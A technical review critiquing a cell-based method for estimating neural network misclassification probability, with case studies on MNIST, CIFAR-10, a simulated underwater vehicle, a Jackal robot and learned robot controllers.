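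In the journal article, Dong and colleagues also calculated the average cell error for the same balls with equal weights. They report that this unweighted average settled above the test error for both normally trained networks. For MNIST, it was therefore above the test error of 0.0235, while the weighted average was 0.000474. If both figures come from the same run, only the weights differ, so the weighting must have lowered the estimate by a factor of at least 50. The errors must then occur in balls whose average weight is no more than 2% of the average across all balls.

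Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to a very "unbalanced" operational profile, in which a few kinds of input are much more common than the rest. They see further signs of this in the relatively loose upper bound and in the variance, which fluctuated as they added balls. They consider the CIFAR-10 profile flatter, which would explain why its weighted and plain averages are closer together.

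An uneven density is plausible for handwritten digits. Most people write the digit 1 similarly, so its compressed images probably lie close together and receive high densities. Odd or ambiguous digits, which a classifier is more likely to get wrong, would receive low densities. This explains why the weights have a large effect on the MNIST result, but it does not show that the estimate should use them.

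### Why the weights count the profile twice

Dong and colleagues weight each ball by its density in their average, and they also assume that the dataset is a random sample from the operational profile. Under that assumption, common kinds of input already appear more often among the images, and so among the balls drawn for testing. The weighted average therefore counts their frequency twice. Dong and colleagues do not discuss this problem.

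Suppose that the input space has two regions of equal size. Region A receives 90% of the inputs and has an error rate of 0.01. Region B receives 10% and has an error rate of 0.2. The true pmi is

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.029$$

A dataset of 1,000 images from this profile would have about 900 in A and 100 in B. Because the regions are equally large, the densities are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, and these become the weights. The estimator then gives

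$$\frac{900 \times 0.9 \times 0.01 + 100 \times 0.1 \times 0.2}{900 \times 0.9 + 100 \times 0.1} = \frac{10.1}{820} \approx 0.012$$

which is less than half the true value. More images would not help, because the ratio stays the same. The plain average of the 1,000 balls, on the other hand, is $(900 \times 0.01 + 100 \times 0.2)/1000 = 0.029$, exactly the true pmi.

More generally, if $\lambda(x)$ is the error rate around input $x$, the weighted average tends towards

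$$\frac{\int Op(x)^2\, \lambda(x)\, dx}{\int Op(x)^2\, dx} = \text{pmi} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Op, \lambda)}{\mathbb{E}[Op]}$$

as the number of balls grows. The covariance and the mean on the right refer to inputs drawn from the profile. If the classifier errs less on common inputs than on rare ones, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too low. This is the usual situation, because a classifier has seen more examples of the common inputs in training. If errors concentrate in the densest part of the profile, the estimate is too high. With a flat profile the two averages agree, so the problem should be small for CIFAR-10 if its profile is as flat as Dong and colleagues believe.

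The objection holds only if the images are drawn from the same density that supplies the weights. Density would be the correct weight if the balls were spread evenly over the latent space, like the cells of a grid. This was the case in the 2021 design, which added each tested cell to the sum once, however many images it contained. That design therefore did not count the profile twice, although it may have missed much of it.

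The correct weight for a ball is the operational density at its centre divided by the density from which the centres were sampled. In the benchmark studies, both densities describe the same set of images, so the ratio is 1 and the unweighted average is correct.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets often do not match the conditions of use. The creators of CIFAR-10 chose to include exactly 6,000 images per class, so a plain average over the dataset does not give the pmi for a system that sees many more ships than frogs. Weights based on the density of the same images would not correct this, because they measure how common an input is in the dataset rather than in use. The assessor would need a second set of images from the field, which could be unlabelled, to weight each ball by the ratio of its field density to its dataset density.

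In the 2021 paper, Zhao and colleagues describe a "naive" version of their model that averages the error rates around the test images and requires the test set to match the operational data. The journal article makes a similar assumption about its dataset, and under that assumption the naive version is unbiased but the weighted version is not. The plain average, which is above 0.0235, is therefore the more defensible estimate for the normally trained MNIST network.

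### Whether the test error is a fair yardstick

All these comparisons treat the test error as a reasonable guide to the true error rate. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, the December 2021 preprint of the journal article) raises the familiar objections about the operational profile and robustness, and adds that a test set is a very small fraction of the input space.

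A mismatch with the profile would affect the cell-based estimate just as much in these studies, because both figures come from the same images. The size of the input space matters less than the preprint suggests, because the precision of an error rate depends on how many inputs are drawn. With 10,000 images, the MNIST figure has a standard error of about 0.0015, no matter how many other images are possible.

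The lack of robustness evidence is a real gap, but including that evidence would normally give a pmi above the test error, because a network that misclassifies 2.35% of clean digits is unlikely to misclassify only 0.05% of digits with added noise.

### Training images among the test points

A reliability estimate should describe how a classifier handles inputs it has not seen before, but the later studies probably measured reliability mostly on training images. For MNIST, the number of balls is 70,000, which is the size of the whole dataset, while the test set has only 10,000 images. The method also assigns a ball to every image in the collected dataset.

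Dong and colleagues do not state that they pooled training and test images, and one passage in the journal article suggests they used only the test images, since it describes the model as adding test cases around data points "in the test set". They could have drawn 70,000 times from 10,000 balls, because the method returns each ball to the list after drawing it. But 70,000 is also the size of the full collection, so pooling is the more likely explanation. The public code should show which images they used.

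If the sample were drawn from the full list, about 63% of the 70,000 MNIST balls would appear in it at least once, because some would be drawn several times. Six out of seven would be centred on a training image, compared with five out of six for CIFAR-10. The reported error rates show how much the use of training images could matter even before noise is added.

| Network | Error on training images | Error on test images | Error on both together |
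|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 0.0051 | 0.0235 | 0.0077 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0173 | 0.0212 | 0.0179 |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 0.0190 | 0.0854 | 0.0301 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.0013 | 0.1628 | 0.0282 |

The last column is the average of the two published errors, weighted by the number of images, assuming both refer to unaltered images. For the normally trained MNIST network, pooling reduces the error by a factor of three. However, the plain average over the same balls is still above the test error, so pooling is not the main reason for the low MNIST estimate. That plain average would probably have been even higher without the training images.

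The effect on CIFAR-10 is more serious, because pooling hides a difference between two networks. Adversarial training nearly doubled the error on unseen images, from 8.5% to 16.3%. On the pooled images, however, the adversarially trained network appears slightly more accurate than the other.

The sample size raises another problem. Dong and colleagues argue that the variance formula can ignore uncertainty about the weights and the balls' error rates if both estimators are fairly reliable and far fewer balls are drawn than are on the list. In the MNIST study the two numbers are the same, and in the CIFAR-10 study the sample is 42% of the list. Most of the uncertainty then comes from the sources that the formula omits, because the choice of balls contributes little.

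An assessor can avoid using training images as test points without giving up much data. The density estimate needs no labels and can use every available image, while the assessor centres the balls only on images outside the training set.

### Labels for decoded images

Each ball surrounds an image that the decoder rebuilt from eight or sixteen numbers, but the ball's label comes from the original image. The rule for choosing the radius does not guarantee that this label is correct everywhere in the ball.

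By the definition of r-separation, an input with a different label must be at least $2r$ away from the original image. For MNIST that distance is 0.738, so a ball of radius 0.3 around the decoded image is guaranteed to exclude such inputs only if the decoded image differs from the original by less than 0.438 at every pixel. For CIFAR-10 the corresponding limit is 0.112, or about 29 of the 255 steps on the brightness scale. An image decoded from sixteen numbers cannot reproduce the details of a photograph, and a blurred edge could easily change some pixels by more than that.

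The label can still be right when the guarantee is broken, since a blurred ship usually still looks like a ship. But some decoded images may no longer show a recognisable object, and the method would then count a reasonable answer as an error. This could partly explain why the CIFAR-10 estimate for the normally trained network is 3.7 times its test error.

Unrecognisable images are unlikely to be the main cause of the normally trained network's pmi of 0.3152. If Dong and colleagues used the same decoded images and labels for both CIFAR-10 networks, such images should have caused errors in both. The adversarially trained network has a pmi of only 0.0968, so roughly two-thirds of the 0.3152 must then come from something specific to the normally trained network, such as sensitivity to noise or blur. Dong and colleagues also separately examined random inputs around one CIFAR-10 image. The normally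 trained network misclassified 42% of them, while the adversarially trained network made practically no errors.

### Two opposite verdicts on adversarial training

Dong and colleagues conclude from the benchmark results that adversarial training improves reliability. It reduced the estimated pmi by a factor of 2.7 for MNIST and 3.3 for CIFAR-10.

On MNIST, test error fell only from 2.35% to 2.12%, which supports the direction of this result but not its size. With 10,000 test images, a change this small could be due to chance. Adversarial training altered pixels by at most 0.078, about a quarter of the noise in an MNIST ball, so the networks were tested on much larger changes than those used in adversarial training.

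For CIFAR-10, the two measures rank the networks in opposite order. The adversarially trained network's pmi is about a third of the other network's, but its test error is almost twice as high. A developer who used the pmi to choose a network for a robot would therefore choose the adversarially trained one, which misclassifies about one in six new photographs, compared with about one in twelve for the other.

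The choice could be right if the camera produced images with strong random noise in every pixel, which the normally trained network seems to handle poorly. In most uses, however, images differ because of lighting, angle or distance. Dong and colleagues mention lighting as a natural variation that their assumption of uniform noise within a ball may not represent. The adversarially trained network's pmi is also well below its test error, which is hard to explain by noise but would be easy to explain if most of the balls surrounded training images. The CIFAR-10 results are good evidence that adversarial training made the network less sensitive to pixel noise, but weak evidence that the network would make fewer errors in use.

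### Computing time

Dong and colleagues ran their experiments on an AMD EPYC 7452 server processor and an Nvidia A100 data-centre graphics chip. They report 0.43 seconds per ball for MNIST and 6.74 seconds for CIFAR-10. Processing the balls one after another would take the following total times.

| Run | Regions tested | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2021 design | 170,000 latent cells | 20 hours |
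| MNIST, later design | 70,000 balls | 8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 2021 design | 23,000 latent cells | 43 hours |
| CIFAR-10, later design | 25,000 balls | 47 hours |
| CIFAR-10, one ball for every image | 60,000 balls | 112 hours |

These totals are rough. The papers give the same times per region for both designs, although a latent cell in the 2021 design required many balls and a region in the later design is a single ball. At least one pair of figures may therefore not refer to a full region. The work is easy to divide among machines because the result for each ball does not depend on the others.

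Researchers could check the objections to the published estimates with a feasible amount of computation by placing balls only around the 10,000 test images of each collection and weighting them equally. At the reported speeds, this would take about 70 minutes per network for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10.

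## Object recognition by a simulated underwater vehicle

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are not part of a working system, so the operational profile in those studies could only describe a collection of images. The underwater vehicle is the first image case in which the images come from a system performing a task. Dong and colleagues designed an inspection mission, ran it repeatedly in a simulator with random disturbances, and applied the cell-based model to images from the vehicle's camera.

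### The mission and the vehicle

Offshore energy companies increasingly use autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) to inspect oil rigs, pipelines and wind-farm cables. This reduces the need for divers and crewed support ships, but brings a robot close to expensive and sometimes dangerous equipment. In the test mission, the vehicle follows a series of way-points, recognises objects along the route, inspects the ones of interest and then parks in a docking cage.

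Dong and colleagues list four properties of a successful mission that bear on recognition. The vehicle must correctly recognise every object it has to inspect, collide with nothing, keep a minimum distance from each recognised object, and dock safely. These properties apply to a whole mission, whereas the pmi is measured per image. If the vehicle has to identify six objects from one image each, with independent errors and a pmi of 0.01, it would make at least one recognition error in about 5.9% of missions.

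The simulated vehicle is a copy of a customised BlueROV2 in the researchers' laboratory. Eight thrusters let it move and turn in every direction. It carries a stereo camera, a sonar, a depth sensor, an inertial measurement unit and a Doppler velocity log, which measures speed from the echoes of sound pulses. An on-board Nvidia Jetson Xavier computer processes the data, and a cable can link the vehicle to a computer at the surface for monitoring or remote control.

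### What depends on the detector

The vehicle recognises objects with YOLOv3, a neural network for object detection. It draws boxes around the objects it finds and labels each box, whereas a classifier gives one label to a whole image. Dong and colleagues chose YOLOv3 mainly for its speed, up to 100 images per second, because underwater robots have limited computing power and energy.

The detector is one of several modules in the vehicle's software. One module calculates distances from the two camera images. Another combines camera, velocity log and inertial sensor data to work out the vehicle's position and build a three-dimensional map. A path planner uses the map to steer around obstacles, and a controller drives the thrusters along the planned path. The detector's output determines which objects the vehicle inspects and what images it collects.

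A mislabelled oil barrel should therefore still appear on the map as a solid obstacle, but the vehicle might skip the inspection or keep the wrong distance. In the group's hazard analysis, the detector also sends data directly to the path planner, so a wrong label could cause erratic navigation or a collision.

### A pool for training and a tank for testing

The simulator combines Gazebo, a widely used robotics simulator, with software for underwater dynamics. Dong and colleagues built two virtual environments. One has the same dimensions as the real wave tank at Heriot-Watt's Ocean Systems Laboratory, and they used it for test missions. They collected training images in the other, a larger pool, so that the detector would not simply learn what the tank looks like. The larger pool also let them place objects further apart.

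The tank contains six objects: the docking cage, an oil barrel, a pipe, a floating ball, a gas tank and a smaller gas canister. A configuration file sets the way-points, and random noise makes the images differ between runs of the same mission.

Separating the two environments is good practice, but it tests the detector on only a small change of scene. The same software renders both environments, and the vehicle looks for the same six kinds of object in each. A real gas canister may be rusty, half buried or covered in algae, and the study does not test whether the detector would recognise one in that condition.

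### From camera images to norm balls

Each image has 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 196,608 numbers. A variational autoencoder compresses these to eight numbers, the same number used for the much simpler MNIST digits.

Dong and colleagues first removed all images with more than one label, because the method needs a single correct label for each region. They mention that one could instead use the label of the dominant object, such as the one with the largest box. They then estimated the separation distance $r$ from the remaining images and chose a norm-ball radius of 0.06. Random noise in a ball can thus change each colour value by up to about 15 steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

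From there the estimate follows the later design for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with density weights and a random sample of $k$ balls. Dong and colleagues estimated this for two detectors, one trained normally and one adversarially, and also calculated the unweighted average for each.

The case study does not define misclassification for a detector, which can return several boxes or none. If the detector draws no box around a pipe, it has given no wrong label, but the vehicle has missed an object it had to inspect. A safety assessor would need to know whether such misses count towards the pmi.

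The compression raises a second problem. The autoencoder's reported reconstruction loss on test images is 0.003048. If this is the mean squared error on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, as is common, a typical colour value in the decoded image is off by about 0.055, nearly the radius of the ball. The largest error in an image is normally well above the typical one, so if $r$ is only slightly above 0.06, many decoded images probably lie too far from their originals for r-separation to guarantee the label.

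Dong and colleagues say that the decoded images preserve the essential features of the objects and blur only the less important background. This may well hold for large objects, but the reported loss is weak evidence that it holds for small ones. If a distant canister filled 10 by 10 pixels and differed from the background by 0.3 in brightness, leaving it out of the decoded image would add only about 0.00014 to the squared error, less than 5% of the reported loss. Training therefore does little to make the autoencoder preserve small objects, and the method could test the detector on an image labelled "gas canister" that no longer shows one.

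### The detector's scores

The usual score for a detector is average precision. A detector attaches a confidence to each box, and lowering the confidence threshold finds more objects but produces more false alarms. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class of object, and the mean over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP). A perfect detector scores 1. An mAP of 0.917 does not imply that the detector mislabels 8.3% of objects, because mAP is not a success rate.

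A box counts as correct only if its label is right and it overlaps enough with the true box. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The journal article does not state the required overlap, but its figures for normal training match the 50% column in the 2021 preprint by Zhao and colleagues, which also includes scores for 75%.

| Object | Normal training, 50% overlap | Adversarial training, 50% overlap | Normal training, 75% overlap |
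|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 0.971 | 0.914 | 0.725 |
| Floating ball | 0.909 | 0.883 | 0.425 |
| Gas canister | 0.874 | 0.843 | 0.603 |
| Gas tank | 0.993 | 0.938 | 0.768 |
| Oil barrel | 0.843 | 0.830 | 0.579 |
| Docking cage | 0.911 | 0.715 | 0.337 |
| Mean (mAP) | 0.917 | 0.854 | 0.573 |

Adversarial training lowered the score for every object. The docking cage had by far the largest drop, which accounts for about half of the fall in the mean. This drop is a concern because every mission ends with docking.

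The scores for 75% overlap show how precisely the normally trained detector locates objects. A box of the right size can be off to one side by up to a third of its width and still pass the 50% test, but by no more than a seventh to pass the 75% test. Under the stricter test, the score for the docking cage falls from 0.911 to 0.337, the lowest of the six. The vehicle has other sensors to guide it into the cage, so this does not mean that docking would fail two times out of three. But imprecise boxes would not affect a pmi that counts only labels.

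### What the pmi charts show

Dong and colleagues plot the pmi, its variance and its upper bound against the number of balls tested. The estimates stabilize as that number grows. The operational profile is fairly flat, as it was for CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained detector has the lower pmi.

Neither the text nor the tables give values for the pmi, its upper bound or the number of balls, so the paper shows the direction of the improvement but gives no number for its size. It also does not compare the pmi with a required error rate, which would be necessary for deciding whether to use the vehicle.

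As with CIFAR-10, the two measures rank the detectors in opposite order. The likely explanation for CIFAR-10, that most norm balls surrounded training images, fits poorly here because both detectors score slightly higher on test images than on training images (0.917 against 0.906 with normal training, and 0.854 against 0.847 with adversarial training). A real gain in resistance to pixel noise or to the blur of decoded images seems more likely. The similar scores might also mean that the simulated test images closely resemble the training images, in which case the test scores are weak evidence of how either detector handles unfamiliar scenes.

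The pmi can also fall while the detector gets worse at recognizing one object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all six objects are equally common and that the detector mislabels 10% of each. If adversarial training halves the error rate for five of them but doubles it for the docking cage, the average error rate still falls from 10% to 7.5%. Separate estimates for each object would reveal the increase without requiring new images.

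### What a simulated profile leaves out

Because the profile is fairly flat, the double weighting found in the MNIST study should matter little here. But the density estimate also has little effect on the result, which depends almost entirely on which images are in the dataset. The researchers determined that when they placed the objects and set the way-points.

At best, the profile therefore describes the virtual missions accurately. Whether it also describes missions at a real wind farm depends on how similar the simulated routes, distances and objects are to the real ones. Dong and colleagues suggest correcting a mismatch with expert knowledge or data from earlier, similar products. For this vehicle, recordings from real inspections would be the obvious source.

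Removing the images with several labels changes the profile further. In a small tank with six objects, views of two or more at once are probably common and likely to be harder, because one object can hide part of another. As an invented example, if 30% of images showed several objects and the detector erred on 10% of those but only 2% of the rest, the true error rate would be 4.4%, while an estimate from the single-object images would be 2%. The size of the real difference cannot be determined from the study.

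Successive images from a moving camera are also far from independent. If the vehicle inspects a pipe for a minute and passes a canister in five seconds, it records twelve times as many images of the pipe. An error rate per image would then give the pipe twelve times the weight, even though the mission requires the vehicle to recognise both. Thousands of images of the docking cage might come from only 20 approaches. The upper bound accounts for the random choice of balls from the dataset, but not for the small number of missions that may have produced the dataset.

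In the 2021 preprint, Zhao and colleagues propose counting only one input per object, the image in which it first becomes large enough in the camera's view, which they call its "birth". This makes the inputs much closer to independent. The case study does not mention restricting its dataset to these images, which are likely to be harder than average because the object is still small and the autoencoder is most likely to lose small objects.

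The same preprint divides object detection into four functions: labelling an object correctly, locating it, doing so in time and tracking it from one image to the next. The pmi covers only the first. Zhao and colleagues leave the other three for future work and suggest defining a separate reliability measure for each. If a vehicle labelled a pipe correctly but two seconds too late, it could come too close to the pipe, but its label would still count as correct under the pmi.

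### Cloudy water and faulty sensors

The noise inside a norm ball poorly represents the effects of real water on an image. Suspended particles scatter light and reduce contrast across the whole image. A simple model of this haze blends every pixel with a uniform grey. If the grey is halfway between black and white, a blend of only 12% changes a black pixel by 0.06, which reaches the edge of the ball. Thicker haze moves any image with very dark or very bright pixels outside the ball.

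Even thinner haze would almost never appear in the test, because uniform sampling changes each of the 196,608 colour values independently and the chance that nearly all shift towards grey is negligible. Multilevel splitting finds errors more efficiently, but it still estimates the proportion of errors under the same uniform noise. The estimated error rate of a ball can therefore be very low even if light haze would make the detector fail.

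Operators of real vehicles monitor image quality during missions. *Remote Awareness of Image Quality for Multiweek Shore Launched AUV Surveys* describes a 21-day campaign in which a vehicle visited three sites up to 170 km from shore. The researchers developed a score for the quality of seafloor images, which the vehicle calculated on board and sent to operators by satellite. With a similar score, an operator using the cell-based model could stop relying on the pmi when the water became cloudier than in the data used to estimate it.

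Faults elsewhere in the vehicle can alter the profile too. If the velocity log fails, the vehicle may drift off its route and photograph objects from angles and distances that are rare in the dataset. *Failure Modes and Reliability Analysis of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2025), a review of 150 studies, sorts failures into six subsystems: propulsion, navigation, communication, power, environmental detection and emergency equipment. Object recognition fits best under environmental detection, but propulsion and navigation faults also affect the camera's images. The BlueROV2 study includes random noise in its missions but describes no tests with failed sensors or thrusters.

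The detector can also affect the profile. In use, a wrong label could send the vehicle along a different path, where it would record different images. The published comparison appears to use one dataset for both detectors, so it does not account for this feedback. A new comparison could include it by letting each detector steer the simulated vehicle and collecting a separate set of images for each.

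### The case for simulation and the planned tank trials

Dong and colleagues argue that simulation in certification is necessary for many reasons and acceptable under certain conditions. These include that developers can justify how realistic the simulation is, that it covers enough scenarios, and that at least some real-world testing confirms it. They consider a full defence of its use beyond the scope of their article.

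These conditions are reasonable, but the case study does not yet meet them. The virtual tank has the dimensions of the real one, but the article reports no comparison between simulated and real images. The scenarios cover only one tank and six objects. Dong and colleagues expected the detector to be easy to transfer to real robots and the experiments to be reproducible in real water tanks, but the underwater part of the study includes no real-world testing.

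They planned to test it in a physical wave tank, where they could generate waves and change the lighting, but they do not appear to have published such a study. The University of Liverpool's project page announced a demonstration on two real vehicles, but none of the five publications it lists reports such a trial. This is weak evidence that the trials did not take place, since the list stops in 2021 and omits even the journal article. The final version of that article still lists the wave tank as future work.

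A modest trial of fifty missions with six objects each would give 300 encounters. If the vehicle recognised every object correctly and the encounters were independent, the trial would show with 95% confidence that the error rate per encounter was below 1%. Repeated runs in one tank are not fully independent, so the researchers would have to vary the object positions, lighting and water clarity. They could also use the recordings to check whether the simulated profile gives real images a reasonable density, and whether the pmi from simulation predicts the errors in the tank.

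Vanderbilt University's *BlueROV2 Autonomy* is a software package for the same type of vehicle, from the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. It simulates a fault-tolerant BlueROV2 in Gazebo, and its developers also prepared it for the real vehicle. A project that combined such a package with the cell-based model could test how faults affect the profile before putting the vehicle in the water.

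### Assurance of underwater vehicles since the study

More recent work covers a large real programme rather than a small simulated vehicle, but addresses a different part of the problem. In *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, King and Nair (2025) describe how they built an assurance case for a defence demonstrator. The engineers had designed the vehicle around digital system models, so King and Nair based the safety work on those models too. For the autonomous functions, they used SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), a method from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy in York.

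King and Nair had trouble finding evidence that anyone had used either approach on a real system, particularly in defence, so they had to work out much of the implementation themselves. This suggests that in early 2025 there was little practical experience with even the general methods for assuring such vehicles, let alone with a specialised estimate of one classifier's error rate.

SACE does address one weakness of the BlueROV2 study, which had no independent means of checking its simulated operational profile. Under this University of York guidance, developers first define what the system does autonomously. They then define and validate a model of its operating environment, followed by the scenarios it will meet, and only afterwards look for hazards. For an inspection vehicle, the environment model would presumably specify how cloudy the water may be, how strong the currents are and which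 objects are present. An assessor could then check a simulated operational profile against it.

Research on inspection vehicles also continues at the University of York, where one project aims to monitor offshore wind farms and coastal defences with underwater vehicles and sensors linked by sound. Its researchers are developing small machine-learning models for the vehicles and the safety assurance needed to use them. Another York project, on how surface and underwater vessels make decisions, addresses the difficulty of proving that a system trained on data will stay within safe limits. Its researchers are looking for an alternative to purely learning-based systems, whereas the cell-based model is meant to measure how often a trained network fails without replacing it.

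## Physical robots: traffic-sign detection and learned control

The research group tried the cell-based model on only one physical robot, a small wheeled vehicle called a Jackal. Its camera records a real scene, so the study could test whether the procedure runs on real images, which was not possible with the simulated underwater vehicle. The Jackal study is also the only published case in which adversarial training made the estimated reliability worse.

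The group has also assessed robots that use a neural network to control their movements. Those studies use the same idea of weighting local results by how often each situation occurs, but they concern control rather than perception.

### Five signs and two detectors

Dong and colleagues gave the Jackal the single task of detecting five kinds of traffic signs. They trained the YOLOv3 detector twice on the same images, once normally and once adversarially, and followed the same estimation steps as for the underwater vehicle. The table gives average precision on test images.

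| Sign | Normal training | Adversarial training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.995 | 0.791 | −0.204 |
| Park | 0.982 | 0.821 | −0.160 |
| Cycle | 0.986 | 0.887 | −0.100 |
| Cross | 0.989 | 0.985 | −0.004 |
| One-way | 0.990 | 0.520 | −0.470 |
| Mean (mAP) | 0.988 | 0.801 | −0.188 |

The mean fell three times as far as it did for the underwater vehicle. The one-way sign accounts for half of the fall, while the value for the cross sign barely changed. The article does not explain this difference.

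The adversarially trained detector scored only 0.540 for the one-way sign on its own training images, so it had never learned that sign properly. Its mean score on those images was 0.814, close to its test score. Dong and colleagues describe the fall as a loss of generalisation, but that term usually means that a network does well on its training images and worse on new ones. If the group replaced all the original training images with altered ones, as it did for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the detector never saw an unaltered sign in training, and mixing some originals back in would be an obvious remedy to try.

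### When adversarial training raises the pmi

Adversarial training lowered the estimated pmi in the three earlier image studies, but Dong and colleagues report that it can harm reliability for the Jackal. They attribute this to the detector losing too much accuracy as it gained robustness. As with the underwater vehicle, they plot the estimates without giving values in the text or tables, so the size of the increase is unknown.

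The explanation is plausible because the gap between the mAP and a perfect score grew seventeenfold, from 0.012 to 0.199, whereas for the underwater vehicle it less than doubled. But with one training run of each kind, the study cannot show how much accuracy a detector can lose before the pmi starts to rise. That would take a series of detectors trained on increasingly strong alterations.

Which images a model loses accuracy on may affect the reliability estimate as much as the size of the loss. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only on new images, which the norm balls probably mostly missed. The Jackal's detector did badly on both training and test images, so the estimate would reflect the loss whichever images the group used.

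The result counts in the method's favour because the pmi agreed with the accuracy scores, whereas a plain robustness score could have favoured the adversarially trained detector.

### The product as a slogan and as a formula

Dong and colleagues use the Jackal to illustrate their conceptual equation for deep learning (DL), "DL reliability = generalisability × robustness". The equation works well as a slogan because it makes reliability low whenever either factor is low, and a developer who improves one factor at the expense of the other may reduce reliability overall.

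If mAP roughly stands in for generalisability, adversarial training divided generalisability by 1.23 on the Jackal, and robustness would have to rise by the same factor to compensate. Robustness cannot exceed 1, so this would be impossible if the normally trained detector's robustness were already above 0.81.

As a formula, the product is incomplete. Let $G$ be the share of inputs that a classifier gets right, and $R$ the probability that a right answer stays right after a small random change to the input. Some changes also turn a wrong answer into a right one; let $Q$ be the probability of that. If the pmi counts errors on the changed inputs, then

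$$1 - \text{pmi} = G R + (1 - G)\, Q$$

The slogan includes only the first term. For an accurate classifier, the second term is small, so omitting it makes the classifier look only slightly worse than it is. The product is therefore a reasonable approximation if $R$ is the average over correctly classified inputs only.

The published estimates do not fit it, however. Dividing $1-\text{pmi}$ by the test accuracy gives the robustness that the product would require.

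| Classifier | Test accuracy | 1 − estimated pmi | Robustness required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens set | 0.9820 | 0.9951 | 1.013 |
| DS-1 | 0.9200 | 0.9917 | 1.078 |
| DS-2 | 0.9921 | 0.9948 | 1.003 |
| MNIST, normal training | 0.9765 | 0.9995 | 1.024 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.9788 | 0.9998 | 1.021 |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 0.9146 | 0.6848 | 0.749 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.8372 | 0.9032 | 1.079 |

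Six of the seven values are above 1, which is impossible for a probability. Including the missing term does not solve the problem, because random noise would have to correct 98% of the normally trained MNIST network's wrong answers without spoiling any right ones. The estimates are probably more to blame than the slogan, since they are too low for the reasons given in the earlier sections. A developer could still use the full formula as a quick check, because an estimated pmi well below the test error implies that noise mostly helps the classifier.

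### What the physical robot added

The Jackal study shows that the procedure can run on images from a real camera, with real lighting and backgrounds. Dong and colleagues report that the estimates converged and their variance shrank as they tested more norm balls. They conclude that their methods can adapt to different real-world applications. The study supports this in the sense that every step produced a result, but convergence does not show that the result is accurate, because an estimate with the wrong weights or labels also converges.

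Real images also appear to have been harder to compress. The autoencoder's reconstruction loss on training images was 0.0113, more than four times the loss for the simulated underwater images. If this is again a mean squared error, a typical pixel value is off by about 0.11. Losing small details was already a risk for the underwater images, but it matters more for traffic signs because two signs may differ only in a small symbol.

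The article does not report the norm-ball radius for the Jackal, the number of images, or the routes, distances and lighting. The operational profile is therefore the distribution of whatever images the researchers collected. The article also does not describe the robot acting on a sign, for example by stopping, and it includes no hazard analysis for the vehicle. In effect, the robot only collected images, and the group later ran the assessment on those stored images.

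Most importantly, the article never compares a predicted pmi with errors counted in operation, for the Jackal or any other system. A video demonstrates the robot, but the article does not report how many signs the robot passed or how many it mislabelled.

Such a count would be fairly easy to make with a ground robot. If the predicted pmi were 0.02, 1,000 independent encounters with signs should produce about 20 errors, and a count outside the range of roughly 11 to 29 would be evidence against the prediction. The researchers could drive a fixed route and run both detectors on the same recordings, which would also test whether adversarial training increased the errors. They would have to count each encounter only once, however many video frames it filled.

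### From wrong labels to crashes

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. The trained network, called a policy, turns sensor readings directly into commands such as a speed and a turning rate. A single command is rarely right or wrong in itself, so an assessor has to examine whole trajectories to see where a long series of commands takes the robot.

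An assessor of an image classifier has to infer the correct label for every region, sometimes from the classifier's own answers. This is one of the main difficulties of the image studies. It does not arise when failure means that a vehicle hits an obstacle, because a collision does not depend on anyone's label. However, the assessor then has to know how the vehicle moves and how its surroundings affect it.

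*Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes how the two problems correspond. The table lists the main points.

| | Image classifier | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | Probability of misclassification per random image | Probability of a crash per random starting state |
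| Operational profile | How often each kind of image occurs | How often each starting state occurs |
| Region tested | Norm ball around an image | Norm ball around a starting state |
| Test in each region | Sampling to find the share of errors | Calculating everywhere the vehicle could go |
| Standard of correctness | Label of the central image | No contact with an unsafe area |

An earlier study by members of the same group is useful mainly for the range of properties it checked. It did not use norm balls or a profile of starting states.

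### A ground robot among obstacles

In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021) studied a TurtleBot3 Waffle Pi, a small wheeled robot with a 360-degree laser scanner. They trained its policy in a simulated maze and built a physical laboratory course with fixed and moving obstacles. The robot had to reach a goal without hitting anything.

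They first record a set of trajectories and reduce each moment to a risk level. In their example, more than 3 metres from the nearest obstacle is negligible risk, 2 to 3 metres is the first level of risk, and 1 to 2 metres is the second. The experiments use three such levels plus a crash state. They then count how often the robot moves from one level to another. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of moves from level $i$ to level $j$, the estimated probability of that move is

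$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_{j} n_{ij}}$$

These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. A program called a probabilistic model checker uses the chain to calculate quantities such as how likely the robot is to crash and how long it takes to get into danger. The highest risk level short of a crash counts as critical.

| Property | What the score measures | Effect of more sensor noise |
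|---|---|---|
| Safety | Probability that a mission ends without a crash | Falls |
| Robustness | Probability of still ending without a crash after a critical situation | Falls |
| Detection | How early the robot first gets into a critical situation | Rises |
| Resilience | How little the robot departs from negligible risk in missions without a crash | Rises |

Dong and colleagues also define recovery, the time from a critical situation back to negligible risk, but the available model checkers could not calculate it. They built the chains from up to 500 trajectories. The results hardly changed beyond 300, and they used 300 in the later experiments. They varied the noise parameter from 0.1 to 2.0. They present the scores only as curves.

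The names "detection" and "resilience" are misleading. A high detection score means the robot gets into trouble quickly, so the rise with noise is not an improvement. Resilience rises partly because the calculation leaves out missions that end in a crash, which would often have had the worst scores. The paper itself mentions the effect of leaving out these missions.

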